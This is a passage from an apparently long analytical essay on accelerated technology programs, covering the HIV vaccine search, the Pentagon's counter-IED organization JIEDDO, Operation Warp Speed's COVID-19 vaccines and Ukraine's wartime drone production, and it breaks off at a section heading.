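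Cheap oil ended the program, but it would almost certainly have missed its targets anyway. Higher oil prices might have led to a few more plants, perhaps enough to produce the 100,000 to 200,000 barrels a day that Congress's researchers had thought possible.

Like synthetic fuel, the wartime synthetic rubber GR-S cost far more than the natural product, but Japan held the rubber plantations until 1945, so American factories had to keep using it. Iran's oil, by contrast, could be replaced within months. *Why it is Difficult to Implement Industrial Policies* (1986) concluded from the synthetic fuels experience that such long-term programs are unlikely without a lasting crisis or a profound change in the market.

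### The HIV vaccine

Laboratories had learned from cancer research how to detect retroviruses, which copy their genes into the DNA of the cells they infect. HIV, the cause of AIDS, is a retrovirus. On 23 April 1984, about three years after doctors first described AIDS, Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that scientists had found the virus. She hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years, though people often remember this as a promise of a finished vaccine. The first American trial in volunteers began in 1987, only about a year later than she had hoped, but no trial since has produced a vaccine good enough for general use. From the mid-2000s to about 2020, governments, charities and companies spent a combined total of roughly $800 million to $950 million a year trying to develop one.

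Most vaccines imitate an infection that people can recover from. They expose the immune system to a harmless form of a microbe, or a piece of one, so that it can respond quickly to the actual microbe later. A few cells may still become infected, but the immune system usually clears them before the person gets sick.

This approach fails against HIV for several reasons. Almost nobody recovers from the infection naturally, so researchers have no successful immune response to copy. Within days the virus inserts its genes into long-lived immune cells, where it can stay hidden for decades, so a vaccine has to stop nearly every infection at the beginning. The surface protein that antibodies need to bind to is covered in sugars that look like the body's own.

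The virus also mutates extremely fast. It makes about one copying error for every 30,000 letters of genetic code, and its code is about 9,700 letters long, so roughly one new copy in three has a mutation. If the virus infects 10 million cells a day in an untreated person, that is about 3 million mutations a day. There are only about 29,000 possible single-letter changes (9,700 × 3), so each arises about 100 times a day on average. Any change that lets the virus escape an antibody will soon spread. As a result, strains differ enormously from one person to the next, and a vaccine based on one strain may do nothing against another.

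| Trial and year of result | Volunteers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VAX004, 2003 | 5,400, mostly in North America | No protection |
| VAX003, 2003 | 2,500 in Thailand | No protection |
| Step, 2007 | 3,000, mostly in the Americas | Stopped early, with more infections among vaccinated men |
| RV144, 2009 | 16,400 in Thailand | 51 infections with the vaccine and 74 with a placebo |
| HVTN 505, 2013 | 2,500 in the United States | Stopped early, no protection |
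| Uhambo, 2020 | 5,400 in South Africa | 129 infections with the vaccine and 123 with a placebo |
| Imbokodo, 2021 | 2,600 in southern Africa | About 25% fewer infections, which could be chance |
| Mosaico, 2023 | 3,900 in the Americas and Europe | Stopped early, no protection |

RV144, run in Thailand, is the only one of these trials that showed a statistically significant benefit. The vaccinated group had about 31% fewer infections, a difference that was barely significant. The Uhambo trial tested a version of the same vaccine adapted to South African strains and found no benefit, so the RV144 result may have been partly luck.

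An antibody trial gives more reason for hope. Researchers gave about 4,600 people infusions of a single antibody that can block many strains of HIV. It did not reduce infections overall, but it prevented about 75% of those from strains that were sensitive to it, which shows that the right antibodies can protect people. A few infected people develop such antibodies after years of illness, and researchers are trying to get the immune system to make them through a series of different shots. In an early trial of the first shot, 35 of 36 volunteers produced the immune cells that later shots are meant to build on. Researchers are still testing whether a vaccine can work this way.

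Work on drugs went much faster. In March 1987, less than three years after Heckler's announcement, US regulators approved AZT, which a chemist had first made in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment. From 1996, combinations of drugs made HIV a manageable disease. In a 2024 trial of lenacapavir, a preventive drug injected twice a year, none of the 2,134 women who received it became infected. Drugs were more feasible than a vaccine because chemists already knew how to design molecules that block a virus's enzymes.

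### The Pentagon against roadside bombs

Insurgents in Iraq began attacking American troops in 2003 with homemade bombs, which the military called improvised explosive devices, or IEDs. The bombs killed about 50 soldiers that year and 400 in 2005, according to the Center for Public Integrity. In the summer of 2004 General John Abizaid, who commanded US forces in the region, asked for a "Manhattan Project-like" effort against them. He set no deadline, and it was not clear what would count as success.

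The Army started its effort to counter improvised explosive devices (IEDs) with a task force of 12 people and $100 million. In 2006 the Pentagon replaced the task force with the Joint IED Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), which received nearly $3.6 billion in its first year and eventually employed about 1,900 people, most of them contractors. Congress had given JIEDDO over $16 billion by 2009.

JIEDDO tried a huge number of approaches in parallel. In 2006 alone it looked at 857 technologies for countering the bombs themselves, started work on 282 and sent 52 to the troops. One was a vehicle that fired artificial lightning, meant to set off bombs from a distance. It handled steep ground poorly and had to be very close to a bomb to work. Soldiers rejected an unmanned Humvee partly because it gave its operators vertigo.

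#### An opponent who adapted

Devices that worked could become ineffective once insurgents adapted to them. Engine heat triggered some bombs, so a soldier reportedly took a toaster apart and hung it on a pole in front of his Humvee to set them off early. JIEDDO spent $59 million improving the device and buying 16,000 copies. Insurgents then re-aimed their bombs to hit the vehicle behind the pole. JIEDDO also canceled a microwave device for defeating heat-triggered bombs after insurgents learned to shield them. After the lightning vehicle got some publicity, an insurgent website explained how to defeat it.

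Troops found about half of the bombs before they exploded, and this share hardly changed in JIEDDO's first five years. Its director, General Michael Oates, said the best detectors were still dogs, local informants and trained soldiers.

#### No way to keep score

In *Warfighter Support*, Solis (2009) told Congress for GAO that JIEDDO had no reliable way to measure whether its work was effective. JIEDDO published 78 performance measures in December 2008 but set no starting values or goals for them. The number of attacks also depended on troop levels, local holidays and dust storms. But some of the failure was avoidable. When outside analysts found that attacks had increased in areas where JIEDDO was trying one of its ideas, JIEDDO did not analyze the data.

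JIEDDO often cited the rising number of bombs that insurgents needed to cause one casualty. A House subcommittee pointed out that this measure can improve while casualties rise. If insurgents plant 1,000 bombs a month and cause 250 casualties, they need four bombs per casualty. If they then plant 2,000 and cause 400 casualties, they need five, but casualties have risen by 60%.

Raw attack numbers were misleading too. Attacks in Iraq fell from almost 2,000 a month in 2007 to about 500 in 2010, but American and allied troop numbers fell from 182,000 to under 50,000. The monthly rate per thousand troops therefore fell little, if at all, from about 11 attacks in 2007 to at least 10 in 2010. In Afghanistan, bombs killed 268 American soldiers in 2010, compared with 349 in the previous nine years combined.

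This undermined the case for parallel approaches. Unlike the air force in Nelson's example, JIEDDO often could not tell which of its hundreds of candidates were good, so it lost much of the benefit of having a choice.

#### The defenders' case

Oates compared his job to a venture capitalist's. Some people called the failed projects waste, but he called them "risk". JIEDDO had to get equipment to the troops quickly, and he thought it right to consider almost any idea at first. Its best-known success was a family of jammers that blocked the radio signals insurgents used to set off bombs. JIEDDO had bought 47,000 of them by 2008, for more than $3 billion. Early versions also jammed the troops' own radios, but even critics accept that the jammers saved lives.

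JIEDDO's management later improved. GAO's *Warfighter Support* reports that JIEDDO set up a division to evaluate its projects and had fixed its weakness in measuring results by August 2014. It also deployed new equipment faster in 2010–2012 than in 2007–2009. These reforms came after JIEDDO had spent most of its money. In 2016 the Pentagon folded the organization into another agency.

JIEDDO probably saved many soldiers, as its defenders claim, but nobody can say how many, or whether the money would have saved more lives if spent elsewhere. Many people consider heavily armored trucks the most effective protection of the period, but a separate task force bought those, spending $36 billion on more than 22,000 of them.

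### Four causes of failure

The War on Cancer and the HIV vaccine effort fell short of what was promised because scientists lacked necessary knowledge. Trying several approaches at once helps little with this problem, because they may all depend on the same unknown fact. The early HIV vaccines differed in many ways, but none could reliably produce antibodies that block a wide range of strains. Funding basic research does help, but it takes decades. This kind of failure is also the easiest to foresee, as Spiegelman's remark shows. But the atomic bomb program succeeded despite starting without proof of its principle, so a lack of such proof shouldn't rule out every program. The difference may be that by 1941 physicists could calculate roughly what a bomb would need, while nobody in 1971 could say what a cure for cancer would consist of.

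The Synthetic Fuels Corporation shut down because demand for its fuel vanished. The risk was known, even if nobody could have predicted the price of oil in 1986, because cheap foreign oil had already ruined an American plan to make fuel from coal in the 1950s. A sponsor can limit the damage by asking what the program would still be worth if the shock ended early. Small experimental plants would have kept some of their value, while half-built factories had almost none. The V-2 is a related case because it worked but was never worth what it cost Germany.

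JIEDDO had a goal it couldn't measure and an adversary that kept adapting, and each problem made the other worse. When an opponent keeps changing tactics, a device's test results go out of date, so its users have to keep measuring. Speed also matters, because if a countermeasure takes a year to develop and the enemy gets around it in three months, it protects for only a quarter of the time unless others are ready to replace it.

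These causes do not explain every failure. The Soviet N1 rocket had a clear goal, a steady customer and a principle that the Saturn V proved sound, but it failed because of poor testing and divided management.

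## COVID-19 vaccines and Operation Warp Speed, 2020 to 2021

The first COVID-19 vaccine to complete a large trial reached the American public eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 10 January 2020. The fastest earlier vaccine, against mumps in the 1960s, took more than four years, according to *Operation Warp Speed and the Countermeasures Acceleration Group* (Hall and Packard, 2022), an account by people who worked on the American program. The new coronavirus was a much easier target than HIV because most people recover from it. Researchers had also spent years working on the main parts of the vaccine.

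### What was ready in January 2020

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries a gene's instructions to the part of a cell that makes proteins. An mRNA vaccine contains instructions for one viral protein, which the recipient's own cells make and the immune system responds to. Manufacturers have to grow most older vaccines in large cell cultures, but they can make mRNA without cells. They can therefore have a new mRNA vaccine ready for human trials in weeks, whereas a vaccine made from a viral protein typically takes more than a year to reach that point.

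Laboratories could make mRNA efficiently by the 1980s, but it caused inflammation in the body. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania showed that chemically modifying its building blocks almost eliminated this reaction. In 2008 and 2010 they showed that cells also made much more protein from the modified mRNA. The Nobel Assembly (2023), which gave them that year's prize in medicine, notes that Karikó had struggled in the early 1990s to convince funders that the work mattered.

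The mRNA also breaks down easily and does not readily enter cells, so researchers enclosed it in tiny particles of fat. These lipid nanoparticles developed from work on fatty bubbles in the 1960s, and Pieter Cullis's group in Canada did much to develop them for drug delivery. In 2018 US regulators approved the first drug that used them, which carries a different kind of RNA.

The last part was the spike, the protein that a coronavirus uses to enter cells. The spike changes shape during entry, and a vaccine works best if it shows the immune system the earlier shape. This idea came from research on respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections in babies. An RSV vaccine had failed in 1966, and researchers didn't find the early shape of the virus's surface protein until 2013. In 2016, researchers found the corresponding shape of a human coronavirus spike. The next year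 they held the spike of MERS, a deadlier coronavirus, in that shape by changing two of its amino acids. Most approved COVID-19 vaccines use the same two changes, according to *Proscan*, a paper on protein design.

Researchers first tested an mRNA vaccine in mice in 1993 and in people in 2013. According to *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, BioNTech in Germany and Moderna in the United States spent about ten years on research without a product to sell. Lalani, Nagar and colleagues found that the US government had spent at least $337 million on directly relevant research by the end of 2019 (*US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, 2023). This figure is cautious because it excludes $5.9 billion in grants that they judged only indirectly related.

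An mRNA vaccine was therefore within reach by 2020, but nobody had yet shown in a large trial that one could protect people from a disease.

### From sequence to authorization

Researchers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Moderna's partner, used a computer to apply the two changes to the new spike within a day of the sequence's publication. Production for the first human trial began within five days. Moderna delivered the vaccine 42 days after the sequence appeared, according to *mRNA vaccines for COVID-19*.

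Vaccine trials normally have three phases. Phase 1 checks safety in a few dozen people, phase 2 tests doses and immune responses in hundreds, and phase 3 tests whether the vaccine prevents disease, using thousands of people. The table compares Moderna's schedule with a normal one. The normal figures are rough because vaccines vary widely.

| Stage | Rough normal length | Moderna's dates in 2020 | Time taken |
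|---|---|---|---|
| Design and animal tests | 2 to 4 years | 10 January to 16 March | 66 days |
| Phase 1, until phase 2 began | 1 to 2 years | 16 March to 29 May | 74 days |
| Phase 2, until phase 3 began | About 2 years | 29 May to 27 July | 59 days |
| Phase 3, until the application | 2 to 4 years | 27 July to 30 November | 126 days |
| Review | About 1 year | 30 November to 18 December | 18 days |

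Pfizer and BioNTech also began their phase 3 trial on 27 July. They applied for authorization ten days before Moderna, and regulators granted it on 11 December. Health workers gave the first injections outside the trials three days later.

#### Overlapping the trials

Vaccine companies normally wait for the results of one trial stage before paying for the next, because the later stages are the most expensive. In 2020 they overlapped the stages. Every company that had started phase 3 by January 2021 did so before completing phase 1, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). One company told GAO that it spent three weeks reviewing its phase 2 data before starting phase 3, instead of the usual six months.

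At least half of the companies also began human trials before finishing some of their animal studies. They relied on results from earlier vaccines of the same type, or ran the animal studies alongside the human trials. One company had already done more than ten animal safety studies of its technology. This faster start depended on earlier research as much as on urgency.

#### Testing during an epidemic

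A phase 3 trial gives half the volunteers a vaccine and half a placebo, then waits until enough of them get sick. Suppose the placebo group has 15,000 people and the trial needs about 150 cases. That takes two months if 0.5% of the group falls ill each month, but 20 months if only 0.05% does. The companies enrolled far more people than usual, and COVID-19 was spreading fast in the United States in the autumn of 2020.

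Pfizer's trial had about 43,000 participants. By the time of the main analysis, 162 people in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group had fallen ill with COVID-19. The groups were about the same size, so the efficacy, or reduction in cases, was 1 − 8/162, or 95%. Moderna's trial of about 30,000 people had 185 cases in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group, an efficacy of 94%.

#### Faster review

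The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used an emergency authorization, which is temporary and requires less evidence than a full license. It wanted participants followed for a median of two months after their last dose, whereas a license application typically includes at least six months of safety data. The agency also issued guidance to companies much faster than usual, in one case in two weeks instead of a year, according to D'Souza and Snyder in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*. They point out that the FDA could do this only by moving other products down the queue.

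The trials' shorter follow-up probably missed few side effects, because most appear within six weeks of vaccination. Some are too rare for any trial to find. Early monitoring detected about 11 severe allergic reactions per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine, so a trial that vaccinates 20,000 people would probably see none. But longer trials would have shown sooner how quickly protection against infection faded.

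#### Factories before results

Building factories early meant that doses were available as soon as a vaccine was authorized, though it did not bring the authorization forward. By January 2021, five of the six companies in the American program had started large-scale production, although only two had an authorized vaccine. D'Souza and Snyder cite an estimate that if starting early made the program's production capacity available three months sooner, it was worth $390 billion to the United States. The three months are an assumption, but even a much shorter gain would have covered the cost of several unused factories.

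### Six candidates of three types

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020, two months after Moderna's first trial began. It was a partnership between the health and defense departments. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of research at the drug company GSK, led it with General Gustave Perna. It supported six vaccines of three types, with two companies working on each type.

| Company | Type | First production order, 100 million doses | Outcome in the United States |
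|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | Authorized 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion | Authorized 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen | Viral vector | $1 billion | Authorized 27 February 2021, later restricted |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | Never authorized |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | Authorized July 2022 |
| Sanofi–GSK | Protein | $1.8 billion | Never authorized |

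The contract values come from GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). A viral vector is a harmless virus that carries the gene for the spike protein into cells. Protein vaccines contain the spike protein itself and were the only type of the three that had long been used in licensed vaccines.

Choosing different types of vaccine reduced the risk that all the candidates would fail for the same reason. D'Souza and Snyder illustrate this with a model of 20 candidates in development in 2020. The four most promising had a 29% chance of success each. If their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would work was 1 − 0.71^4, or 75%. But three of the four used killed viruses, and allowing for that shared risk reduces the chance to 63%. Replacing one of the three with an mRNA vaccine raises it to 66%, although the mRNA vaccine had only a 22% chance on its own.

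Even three percentage points mattered, because the pandemic was costing the United States an estimated $26 billion a day. Some economists wanted the government to support 15 to 20 vaccine candidates, at a cost of about $70 billion.

### Grants and advance purchases

Operation Warp Speed directly funded companies' trials and factories and made advance purchases, which are binding promises to buy a product before it exists or has been shown to work.

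Pfizer had only an advance purchase agreement, under which the government would pay $19.50 a dose once the FDA had authorized the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered it. Moderna received up to $955 million for development and trials, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed*. Under a separate production contract, the government paid Moderna in installments as it met technical milestones, whether or not the vaccine was authorized. The price was $12.25 a dose, plus a $3 bonus for authorization by the end of January 2021.

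Direct funding can be much cheaper than offering prizes when some vaccine candidates are unlikely to work. D'Souza and Snyder imagine five companies that each need to spend $1 billion and whose chances of success are 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The company with a 10% chance will take part only if success pays at least $10 billion. If the government offers all five companies that prize, it can expect to pay for 1.5 successes, or $15 billion. Funding all five directly would cost $5 billion.

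But companies that are paid in advance may exaggerate their costs or pursue projects they do not believe in. Paying 85% of costs directly and the rest through purchases would cost an expected $6.5 billion in this example, and would still give the companies a reason to deliver a vaccine.

#### Soldiers and supplies

The military's main contribution was logistics. The Army Corps of Engineers helped manage about $1.2 billion of construction, and the program set up trial sites at 61 locations. Officials applied the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders ahead of others, to 18 supply contracts. The Defense Department agreed to lend 16 people to two factories that could not hire enough quality inspectors.

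Manufacturers needed this help because they all wanted the same materials. One factory told GAO it was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for items that had usually shipped within a week before the pandemic.

#### The bill

D'Souza and Snyder put the cost of Warp Speed at about $18 billion. GAO counted at least $20 billion in commitments by mid-March 2021, including purchases made after the program's name was dropped. Both figures are less than the estimated cost of a single day of the pandemic.

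Lalani and colleagues give a higher total, $31.9 billion for mRNA vaccines alone, because they count spending from 1985 to March 2022. About 92% of that went to buying doses, including many for other countries. Research before the pandemic accounted for only about 1%.

### Would Pfizer have done it anyway?

The first vaccine Americans received came from Pfizer, which had taken no research money from Operation Warp Speed and paid for its own trials and factories. After the authorization, Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, indicated that the company did not consider itself part of the program.

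In BioCentury's *Slaoui on Warp Speed’s successes, limitations and lessons* (2021), Slaoui replied that the program had given Pfizer the financial incentive to take the risk. The timing suggests this incentive mattered less for development than he implies. The government placed its order on 22 July 2020, according to *Monoclonal antibodies for COVID-19 therapy and SARS-CoV-2 detection*, five days before Pfizer began its phase 3 trial. By then Pfizer and BioNTech had tested several versions of the vaccine in people. However, Pfizer may have expected an order before then, and a guaranteed sale probably encouraged it to build more capacity.

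Pfizer's vaccine did have public support from elsewhere. The Petrie-Flom Center (2023), a health law institute at Harvard, notes that BioNTech received money from the German government. But the main German grant, of up to €375 million, came in September, when the large trial was already under way.

Moderna, by contrast, had no products, had never run a phase 3 trial and could not easily have raised enough money to run one while also building factories. Without the program, its vaccine would probably have arrived months later.

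The program therefore probably did little to speed up the first authorization, but it greatly increased the supply. In April 2021 the government expected to have received 200 million doses each from Pfizer and Moderna by the end of May, along with 87 million from Janssen, whose vaccine needed only one dose. That would be enough to vaccinate 287 million people, only 100 million of them with Pfizer's doses. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the program's effect, because Moderna and Janssen would have made some doses without it and Pfizer might have sold more.

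### Vaccines from other countries

Several other countries had vaccines at about the same time.

| Vaccine | Type | First authorized for general use | Efficacy in main trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik V (Russia) | Viral vector | August 2020, Russia | 92% |
| Pfizer–BioNTech (US and Germany) | mRNA | 2 December 2020, Britain | 95% |
| Sinopharm (China) | Killed virus | December 2020, United Arab Emirates | 79% |
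| Moderna (US) | mRNA | 18 December 2020, US | 94% |
| Oxford–AstraZeneca (Britain) | Viral vector | 30 December 2020, Britain | 70% |
| CureVac (Germany) | Unmodified mRNA | Never | 48% |

The efficacy figures are not strictly comparable, because the trials took place in different countries and counted cases differently. Russia approved Sputnik V before its large trial, so its early approval date reflects a lower standard of evidence.

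These vaccines show that a country could develop one within a year without Warp Speed. They also received public support. In Britain, for example, government and charitable money sped up the AstraZeneca vaccine, according to *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity*. They don't show what would have happened without a crisis, since the pandemic affected every country.

Sinopharm's vaccine used one of the oldest methods of making vaccines and was ready at almost the same time as the mRNA vaccines. Large trials during an epidemic and cooperative regulators must therefore explain much of the time saved, although mRNA usually gets most of the credit. The newer technology seems to have mattered more for how well the vaccines worked.

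CureVac's result suggests that Karikó and Weissman's discovery was important. The company used mRNA without their modification, and its vaccine was only about half as effective as the other two mRNA vaccines. But CureVac also used a much lower dose and faced newer variants of the virus, which may account for some of the difference.

### Where the program fell short

Warp Speed's official goal was to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021, though people often describe it as having all 300 million by then. By 31 January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the 300 million. In May 2020 Slaoui had promised a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, about ten times the actual number.

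Vaccination was slow as well. Slaoui said in mid-January that the country was giving only a third to a half as many injections as planned. The program had shipped doses wherever the states asked, assuming that each site was ready to use them. Many were not, partly because hospitals were full of COVID-19 patients. The pace then improved, and by 27 March health workers had given about 148 million doses.

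Several candidates had setbacks. Sanofi and GSK had to reformulate their vaccine in December 2020 after it produced a weak response in older people. Merck abandoned its own two candidates the following month and agreed to make Janssen's vaccine instead. Then workers at a Baltimore factory that made both the Janssen and AstraZeneca vaccines mixed up their ingredients and ruined about 15 million doses. In April officials paused the Janssen vaccine because of rare but dangerous blood clots. The country could absorb these failures because it had six candidates.

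#### Weaker results for drugs

Warp Speed also supported drugs, with less success. By late 2021 three antibody treatments had emergency authorization, and they cut hospital admissions among high-risk patients by about 70%. But patients had to receive the early versions by intravenous drip soon after infection, when most were still at home. Slaoui thought that companies should have developed simple injections from the start, and that an antiviral pill would have been the best solution. The first such pills did not reach Americans until December 2021.

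Drug testing was also badly organized. Slaoui complained that researchers had run more than 400 trials, most without a control group, so nobody could tell which drugs worked. NIH tried to test several drugs under one shared plan, but each change needed new approvals, which were slow. Britain did better with a single large trial in its public hospitals. In June 2020, about three months after it began, the trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among the sickest patients.

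D’Souza and Snyder see the contrast between vaccines and drugs as some evidence that Warp Speed's methods worked, since the program managed vaccines much more closely. Closer management probably explains part of the contrast, and the British trial supports this. But the vaccines also had an advantage because researchers already knew which protein to target and how to present it.

### How much sooner

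Nobody would have wanted a COVID-19 vaccine without a pandemic, so the useful comparison is with the same vaccine developed at a normal pace. That would probably have taken 4 to 10 years, so the actual development was roughly 4 to 11 times as fast.

The pandemic had a smaller effect on mRNA vaccines as a technology. Moderna already had an mRNA vaccine against cytomegalovirus in mid-stage trials. If the first mRNA vaccine would otherwise have reached the public between 2025 and 2030, the pandemic saved 5 to 10 years. Measured from the 2005 discovery, development was about 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast as it would have been.

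COVID-19 vaccines prevented an estimated 20 million deaths worldwide in their first year, including 1.1 million in the United States. Hall and Packard credit Operation Warp Speed with saving about that many lives, but the estimate compares having vaccines with having none. If the United States would only have had a smaller supply for a few months without the program, the program saved far fewer people, though possibly still tens of thousands.

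### Declining US support for mRNA vaccines

The US government has since withdrawn much of its support for mRNA vaccines. In January 2025 it awarded Moderna about $590 million to develop mRNA vaccines against bird flu and other pandemic threats, and in May the new administration canceled the company's bird flu contract. That August the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. In March 2026 Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues warned in *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research* that growing scrutiny of such grants could threaten decades of progress.

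Kennedy argued that mRNA vaccines do not protect well against respiratory infections and that the money should go to other methods. Protection against infection did fade within months, but protection against severe illness lasted longer. He also left out the main reason for a government to fund mRNA research, which is that manufacturers can quickly adapt the vaccines to a new virus.

That ability would be hard to recover in an emergency. Slaoui considers an idle vaccine factory useless because it has no trained staff or tested process. He has proposed a permanent network of plants that would keep making vaccines against likely pandemic viruses. For now, commercial sales of COVID-19 vaccines keep some mRNA plants running. But in August 2025 the FDA limited its approval of that season's vaccines to people aged 65 and over and younger people at higher risk, which reduced the market.

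## Drones in the war in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Hundreds of small companies, many founded after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, built the drones that came to dominate the war in Ukraine. They used parts that anyone could buy and worked without a laboratory like Los Alamos or the Radiation Laboratory to lead development.

### What was on the market

In 2022 a soldier could buy a DJI Mavic, a Chinese-made folding camera drone popular with photographers, and use it to look behind enemy lines. Hobbyists had also been racing first-person-view (FPV) drones for about a decade, wearing goggles that showed live video from a camera on the drone's nose. The motors, cameras and radios were cheap, and the software that kept the drone stable was free. A soldier could attach an explosive to a racing drone and fly it into a target, using it as a small guided missile.

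*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Ukrainian workshops began mostly with 7-inch-propeller drones because they were easy to assemble, then moved to 9- and 10-inch propellers to carry heavier loads farther. By swapping parts, they could turn the same model into a bomber, a scout or a radio relay.

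The Islamic State group had already dropped grenades from hobby drones in Iraq in 2016 and 2017, but few armies bought armed hobby drones in large numbers over the next five years.

### Millions of drones

Published production figures count different things, so they show the trend better than the exact level.

| Period | Country | Drones | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Ukraine | Nearly 2 million | All drones built |
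| 2024 | Russia | Over 1.5 million | All drones built, according to President Putin |
| 2025 | Ukraine | 4.5 million | FPV drones the defense ministry planned to buy |
| 2026 | Ukraine | 8 to 9 million | FPV drones built |
| July 2026 | Ukraine | 10 million a year | All drones, according to President Zelensky |
| August 2026 | Ukraine | About 9,000 a month | Long-range drones |
| October 2026 | Russia | 10,000 a month | Long-range drones, according to Ukrainian intelligence |

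Ukraine's 2024 total comes from CSIS. The later Ukrainian output figures come from RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026), Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026), and Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). The last Russian figure comes from NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026). It is consistent with Katola's *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (2026), which describes an order for more than 100,000 drones this year.

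Ukraine's output therefore grew about fivefold in two years. Officials have reasons to exaggerate output, but the state procurement agency also received almost 3.7 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same period of 2025, according to *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026).

Money seems to have limited production more than technology did. In 2025 about 60% of the industry's capacity sat idle because manufacturers had too few contracts. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Ukraine set aside around €30 billion for 9 million drones in 2026. That averages about €3,300 each. Many front-line drones cost only several hundred dollars, so larger models must account for most of the spending.

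### Jamming, cables and cameras

An ordinary FPV drone needs one radio link for the pilot's commands and another for the video. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and the pilot loses control. Pilots can switch to frequencies that the enemy is not yet jamming, but only until the enemy notices. The head of Ukraine's Defence Procurement Agency (2025) said that troops may need drones tuned to one frequency today and another tomorrow.

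A fiber-optic drone unreels a thin glass cable as it flies. Commands and video travel through the cable instead of by radio, so jamming cannot affect them, but the cable adds weight and can snag. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) notes that armies have used wire-guided weapons for decades. Russia gained an advantage by using fiber-optic drones from mid-2024, and a year later Ukraine was still trying to catch up in production. By September 2026, fiber-optic drones made up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%: Ukraine’s National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026).

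Another solution is software that finishes the attack after the signal is lost. The pilot selects a target on the screen, and the drone stores an image of it and steers toward it. Both sides have worked on this since at least mid-2023, with mixed results. In a video from January 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armored vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

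Long-range drones went through a similar contest in 2026, which *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) tracked month by month. Ukraine had tested small interceptor drones in 2025 and now used them in large numbers against Russia's propeller-driven attack drones. By May the interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types. Russia then turned to jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine shot down a smaller share of Russia's drones.

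Russia's response, which seemed to take weeks, drew on work begun much earlier. Its jet drones took about two and a half years to go from experiments to output of 3,000 a month, according to *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*, by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. The outlet's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* gives a lower estimate of 2,000 a month.

### How Ukrainian units buy drones

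Before the 2022 invasion, Ukraine's arms procurement was slow, opaque and dominated by a state-owned company, according to Military Times' *What the Pentagon might learn from Ukraine about fielding new tech* (2025). Volunteers supplied many of the first drones. *Learning from Ukraine's Adaptive Governance in the Defence Sector* (2026) describes how this cooperation between the army and civilians had been developing since Russia first attacked in 2014. The government later created official ways for units to get what volunteers had been buying for them. It also turned from state laboratories to private companies for new designs.

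The best documented of these is DOT-Chain Defence, an online marketplace that began as a pilot with 12 units in the summer of 2025 and has since grown to 486. Each unit orders drones with its state-provided budget from a catalogue of 1,181 items from 300 manufacturers, and the procurement agency handles the contract, payment and delivery. Central purchasing also continues, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Nearly half a million UAVs and other equipment delivered to the military*.

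Units can also earn points for confirmed strikes, such as 40 for a tank and 6 for a soldier, and spend them on equipment. Attack drones film their own approach, so Ukraine can measure results better than the Pentagon could in its campaign against roadside bombs. The points may still favor units whose targets are easy to film over those doing less visible work, such as reconnaissance.

Besides buying from small companies, the state supports them through Brave1, a government platform that gives grants and helps companies test prototypes with the army. According to CSIS, the military can also let companies train recognition software on its combat footage in a protected system. Manufacturers put QR codes on their drones so that soldiers who have a problem can contact the support team directly, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point.

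### Nine days, two months or twelve years

The Defence Procurement Agency reported in August 2025 that the first drones ordered through the marketplace had arrived in under two weeks, more than four times faster than under the standard procedure. One batch arrived in five days, and by 2026 the average delivery took nine days.

The difference in delivery time matters because drones go out of date quickly. If the enemy learns to jam a new frequency after six weeks, a drone that takes nine days to arrive is useful for almost five weeks, while one that takes two months is useless on delivery. Stockpiling drones therefore does not work, as a member of the agency's supervisory board argues in the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Combat brigades received 500 000 items*.

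But nine days is how long it takes to deliver an existing drone. Designing one takes longer, and a new type can still take years to reach mass production, as the Russian jet drones did.

In 2025 GAO found that major American weapons programs take almost twelve years on average to deliver a first usable version, but those programs build things like ships and fighter aircraft. Sweden's Loke counter-drone system is a fairer peacetime comparison for Ukraine's drones. In early 2025 Saab and the Swedish authorities developed and evaluated it in 84 days by reusing proven parts and authorizing departures from the normal process, according to Defense One (2026). Sweden was not at war, although the war in Ukraine had clearly made the work more urgent. Some of Ukraine's speed therefore probably comes from rules that other countries could adopt in peacetime.

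### Was decentralization the reason?

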